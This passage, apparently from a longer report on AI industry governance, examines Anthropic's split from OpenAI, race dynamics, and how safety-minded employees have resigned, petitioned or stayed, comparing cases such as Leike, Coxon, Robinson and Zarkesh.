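Anthropic's founders took much of the group that was concerned about safety and also controlled OpenAI's most important models. New safety staff later replaced them in number, but none had Amodei's authority over research. The departure also left bad feeling. According to *Gods and Demons*, more and more of the people worried about catastrophe came to see Altman in the worst possible light. OpenAI still had a safety faction, but it had less power than before and trusted the chief executive less.

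The 2023 crisis changed the board more than the staff. Fortune (2024) reported that people from technology and business replaced directors with technical and academic backgrounds. Sutskever, the most senior critic of Altman on the board, lost his seat. Employees had learned that directors who challenged Altman could lose their positions within days. Anyone with doubts about Altman now had more reason to leave than to raise them with the board, and Anthropic was an obvious place to go. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, moved there in 2024.

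### Did Anthropic's founding speed up the race?

The argument that Anthropic's split from OpenAI accelerated AI progress starts with the fact that one frontier lab became two. They competed for researchers, chips and customers, and each could point to the other as a reason not to wait. The clearest example is that rumours about Claude helped bring forward the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders had also accelerated progress before they left OpenAI. Amodei says they enlarged GPT-2 and GPT-3 partly because their technique for training models on human ratings did not work on smaller ones. Despite their good intentions, that research showed everyone else how much scale could achieve.

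Amodei's defence is that Anthropic started a "race to the top" on safety. He says its safety policy gave people at other companies "permission" to argue for something similar. The policies that followed are evidence of influence, though many are vague. Anthropic's position at the frontier also gave weight to Amodei's call for slower development in September 2026, which Altman endorsed within hours. A critic without a leading model would probably not have had that effect.

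Nobody can know what would have happened if the founders had stayed. They might have delayed ChatGPT from inside OpenAI, or lost the argument and helped to build it. Google was also developing chatbots, so there would have been a race without Anthropic. Still, the evidence that Anthropic's founding sped up development before 2026 is stronger than the evidence that it slowed anything. Its influence on safety practice is easier to see, but companies can adopt better safety practices and still move faster. Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining until January 2027 is a more direct test of Amodei's theory, because it will slow the race only if competitors do not use the extra weeks to get ahead.

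## Resignations, petitions and the argument over staying

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together and soon raised $124 million. Most employees who lose an argument about strategy don't have that option. They can keep arguing, resign quietly, resign in public, or sign a petition and keep their jobs.

### What a dissenter weighs

The main reason to stay is access. Employees can read unpublished test results, run experiments on the strongest models and talk to the people who decide on launches, and they lose all of this when they leave.

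The value of a safety researcher's inside access depends on who would replace her. Suppose she wins 10 of every 100 disputes with product managers. If her replacement would win 7, she changes 3 outcomes by staying, but if the company could find only someone who would win 2, she changes 8. The case for staying therefore gets stronger as more safety-minded people refuse to work at the lab.

The calculation is different for someone who makes models more capable. If a successor would do much the same work, resigning barely slows the company, and most of the effect comes from what the person says afterwards. Elite researchers are an exception because, as Curi reports, they are extraordinarily scarce.

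Outsiders tend to believe people who gave up a good job to speak out. But a former employee's knowledge goes out of date within months, and some listeners suspect that warnings of danger are advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to cynics who see the company's warnings that way.

Money and contracts also affect whether staff resign or speak out. Staff receive much of their pay in shares, and confidentiality terms still bind them after they leave. A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism that reveals no secret.

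The law protects only some dissenters. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher might not qualify. It also doesn't protect posts on social media, where most of the well-known dissenters made their case.

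### Six cases compared

| Case | Grievance | Method | Company's reply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Products came before safety | Resignation and a series of posts | Altman agreed that OpenAI had more to do | OpenAI dissolved his team and created a board safety committee |
| Exit agreements, OpenAI, May 2024 | Leavers could lose their shares if they would not promise silence | A refusal to sign, then leaks to the press | Altman apologised | OpenAI dropped the terms within a week |
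| "Right to Warn", June 2024 | Staff could not safely warn the public | Open letter from 13 people | OpenAI welcomed debate and pointed to its anonymous hotline | California later protected some disclosures |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Both leading labs were racing to superintelligence | Resignation and seven posts | Amodei mostly agreed with him | Amodei called for slower progress four days later |
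| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Learning from failures had become too dangerous | Resignation and a magazine essay | OpenAI said it kept improving its safeguards | No visible change |
| Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic, November 2026 | Distrust of rivals made cooperation harder | Letter to former colleagues | No known reply | Too early to tell |

### Leike, the exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

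Leike resigned within hours of Sutskever, his co-leader on Superalignment. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, which had left him without influence at the company. Two weeks later he joined Anthropic, another frontier lab, where he could do similar research with its models.

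On the day Leike explained his departure, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox why so few former OpenAI employees had criticised the company. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign exit papers promising never to disparage it or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance, refused, although he thought his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

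Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have existed, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but the threat of losing shares worked whether or not he knew about it. OpenAI released most former staff from their non-disparagement promise, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it had never tied them to vested shares and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

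The "Right to Warn" letter followed on 4 June. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and the other two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. All four of the current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal. They asked companies for four things:

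- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that tolerates open criticism
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

The last request was the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 over a similar question.

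### Coxon and Robinson

Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»*, Vesti.az's Russian-language summary of his posts, reports that he also objected to a private company making such a decision in its corporate Slack.

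His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) put the figure at 169 million within five days, 28 times the audience for Leike's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

The support Coxon received from inside Anthropic was more unusual than the audience. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had largely avoided public rebukes of this kind. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, said Coxon was right and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, junior staff and executives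 at Anthropic are both worried, and their dispute is about whether to keep building.

Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but the two then argued over what Coxon had meant. According to Nate Soares, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, Amodei told the television interviewer Anderson Cooper that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic (*Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res, 2026). Coxon rejected this almost immediately. Amodei's account is hard to defend because Coxon's first post had named both companies.

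Robinson had a narrower complaint. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. His essay in The Atlantic attacked iterative deployment. He wrote that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). Supporters of early release had argued that small failures teach a company how to prevent large ones, but Robinson argued that this works only while the failures stay small.

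Robinson also told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI responded with a general assurance, which is a much easier way to answer a complaint about culture than one about a specific rule. When the complaints were about its exit agreements, OpenAI changed them.

### Zarkesh's argument

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and left about three months before he wrote to his former colleagues. His letter does not accuse them of greed or carelessness. It argues that their good intentions lead them astray, in these steps:

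1. Anthropic's people sincerely believe that they are more likely than their competitors to develop AI well.
2. If so, keeping Anthropic ahead is an altruistic act.
3. Any safety rule that might cost the company its lead then looks like a danger to the world, so it becomes easier to weaken the rule.
4. The case for staying ahead depends on rivals being less trustworthy. Anthropic therefore has a reason to think badly of them, because the better it thinks of them, the harder its own speed is to justify.
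5. Slowing the whole industry requires trust between labs, and the company's own reasoning discourages that trust.

Zarkesh supports the third step with Anthropic's history. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also cites the weaker promise on pausing and a reversed decision on zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store a business customer's data.

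The fourth step also applies to individuals. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and says he did not see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, adds that he once described the company's culture as a "hive mind". He urged his former colleagues to talk to people at other labs, and urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

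Zarkesh's argument explains well why distrust might persist, but it does not show that the distrust is mistaken, because a company can have an interest in believing something true. Several people testified under oath that Altman had misled colleagues, and Zarkesh accepts that Anthropic has historical reasons for its view of OpenAI. His argument is most useful as a warning about how Anthropic will judge proposals to slow down. Every proposal has real faults, so staff can always find a respectable objection to one that would make them lose their lead.

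His main example was OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses, which he called "a true olive branch". According to IT之家, he thought it very dismissive that Amodei's essay gave the disclosure a single sentence. He conceded that OpenAI might favour a limit based on those figures out of self-interest. Anthropic published its own loss curve within days of the letter, which is at least a small sign that it can reciprocate.

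Zarkesh praised Anthropic for its alignment research, its work on regulation, the precedents it set for transparency, and its decisions to admit outside evaluators and delay its next pretraining run. He believes that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world".

Amodei's case for being at the frontier begins with the claim that the chance of an AI disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). On this view, if several companies can build powerful AI anyway, it matters a great deal who they are. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. Zarkesh accepts much of this but doubts that people who believe it can judge fairly when their own company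 has become part of the problem.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 staff at several labs voiced their concerns in a statement rather than by resigning. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it, and that no company or country wanted to slow down alone. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of progress.

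The statement had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The count was 1,171 the next day and had passed 1,300 by 9 September. The statement asked only for a way to stop or slow down later, not for anyone to do so yet.

| Company | Some of the leaders who signed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer; Jack Clark, co-founder |
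| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Dawn Song, vice president of AI research |

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, so employees who signed it were agreeing with management and risked much less than the anonymous OpenAI staff of 2024. Unlike most employee protests, the statement addressed its request to the government and asked nothing of the signatories' employers.

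That makes the signatures weaker evidence of courage, but they were still useful. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. A researcher who later asked for a slower training run could point to the chief scientist's signature. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

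Zuckerberg objected on the day the statement appeared. He wrote that preaching AI doom and centralising control was the more dangerous approach, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. His own chief scientist had signed the statement, and commented that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". Other critics suspected leading companies of using regulation to their own advantage.

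Zuckerberg did not change his position after Zhao signed. In September he again distanced Meta from a coordinated slowdown and said each company was responsible for the safety of its own technology, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported his view that companies could pause if they had safety concerns, and that demand would push them to make their products safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown that a company can pause alone for several weeks. The signatories were worried about a pause long enough for a company to lose its position, which neither has tried. Customers can punish a company for an unreliable product, but they have no way to judge a model the company uses only internally.

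### Should safety-minded people work at a lab?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, before he joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), where he wrote that the kind of AI Anthropic was building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence.

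Carlsmith joined Anthropic because he thought the work itself could matter. Someone will decide how Claude should behave, he reasoned, and only people inside Anthropic can help make that decision. On this view, an employee has to settle only whether their own job makes things better, not whether the company has been good for the world overall. He also took the drawbacks seriously, including the risk that working at a lab would make him less free to speak. He showed the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

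Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern deep learning, argued for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026. He granted that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that motivated reasoning had once kept him from facing the dangers of his own research.

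OpenAI's history supports part of Bengio's argument, since some of the company's most profitable techniques began as safety projects. Bengio also had an interest in the outcome, because he was recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it. That could pay for many researchers, but it is tiny compared with OpenAI's compute budget, so people who move to LawZero will probably give up access to the strongest models.

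In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong post of 29 November, the pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026) attacked the plan that Anthropic's employees are helping to carry out. In CA23's reading, Anthropic wants to race to the most capable AI it can control, spend its lead on alignment research, and then let AI improve itself and "gamble on a pivotal act", a single step that decisively changes the world's situation. Anthropic has not described its strategy in these words.

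CA23 also lists points in Anthropic's favour: few other groups have a complete plan, commercial success brings influence over policy, Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's, and the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might even be the best one. The first objection is practical, since CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month, which would leave very little time for the research. If that estimate is right, the six-week pretraining delay that Amodei announced the next day would use up the lead.

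Soares is less certain than Bengio about what an individual should do, and has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who takes on the job must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Mowshowitz thinks much depends on how hard the technical problem is. A careful company with good people is very valuable if Anthropic's methods can solve the problem, but if they cannot, Anthropic may be the best of the labs and still not be good enough.

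Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, the outside evaluator. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton thought the public would not support restraint while it could not see what the labs were doing. Now that Anthropic lets METR staff in, an evaluator may be able to keep some of an insider's knowledge without depending on a lab for a salary. Only a few people can do this, and Anthropic still controls the access.

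### What the departures changed

The exit agreements are the clearest case of dissent changing a policy. OpenAI had used the terms for years and dropped them within a week of the Vox report. Kokotajlo's refusal alone had not been enough. He had left the month before, and OpenAI changed the terms only after the press had the documents. The concession was also an easy one, since it required no chips and delayed no launch.

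The evidence that resignations influenced larger decisions is weaker. Leike's resignation did not save his team or get it the compute it had wanted. Coxon's resignation came just before Amodei's call for slower progress, but so did the summer's security incidents, the July petition and an argument already under way inside OpenAI. The first reason Amodei gave was how fast AI had advanced since the summer. The huge audience for Coxon's posts may have affected the timing of Amodei's essay more than its content.

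People who stayed can point to some successes. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade the company to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI replied that its policy positions ultimately follow from what it sees in its own technology. If researchers did sway the company, the possibility of their leaving may have achieved more than a resignation would have, which would fit Hirschman's theory.

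All of this evidence comes from people who spoke. Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic, and most who leave any lab never explain why. Those who signed OpenAI's old exit papers could not do so. Coxon told TIME, in a passage that Bengio quotes, that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and tried to do their own work as safely as possible. Some of them may have prevented serious mistakes and others may have stopped objecting years ago, but outsiders cannot tell which.
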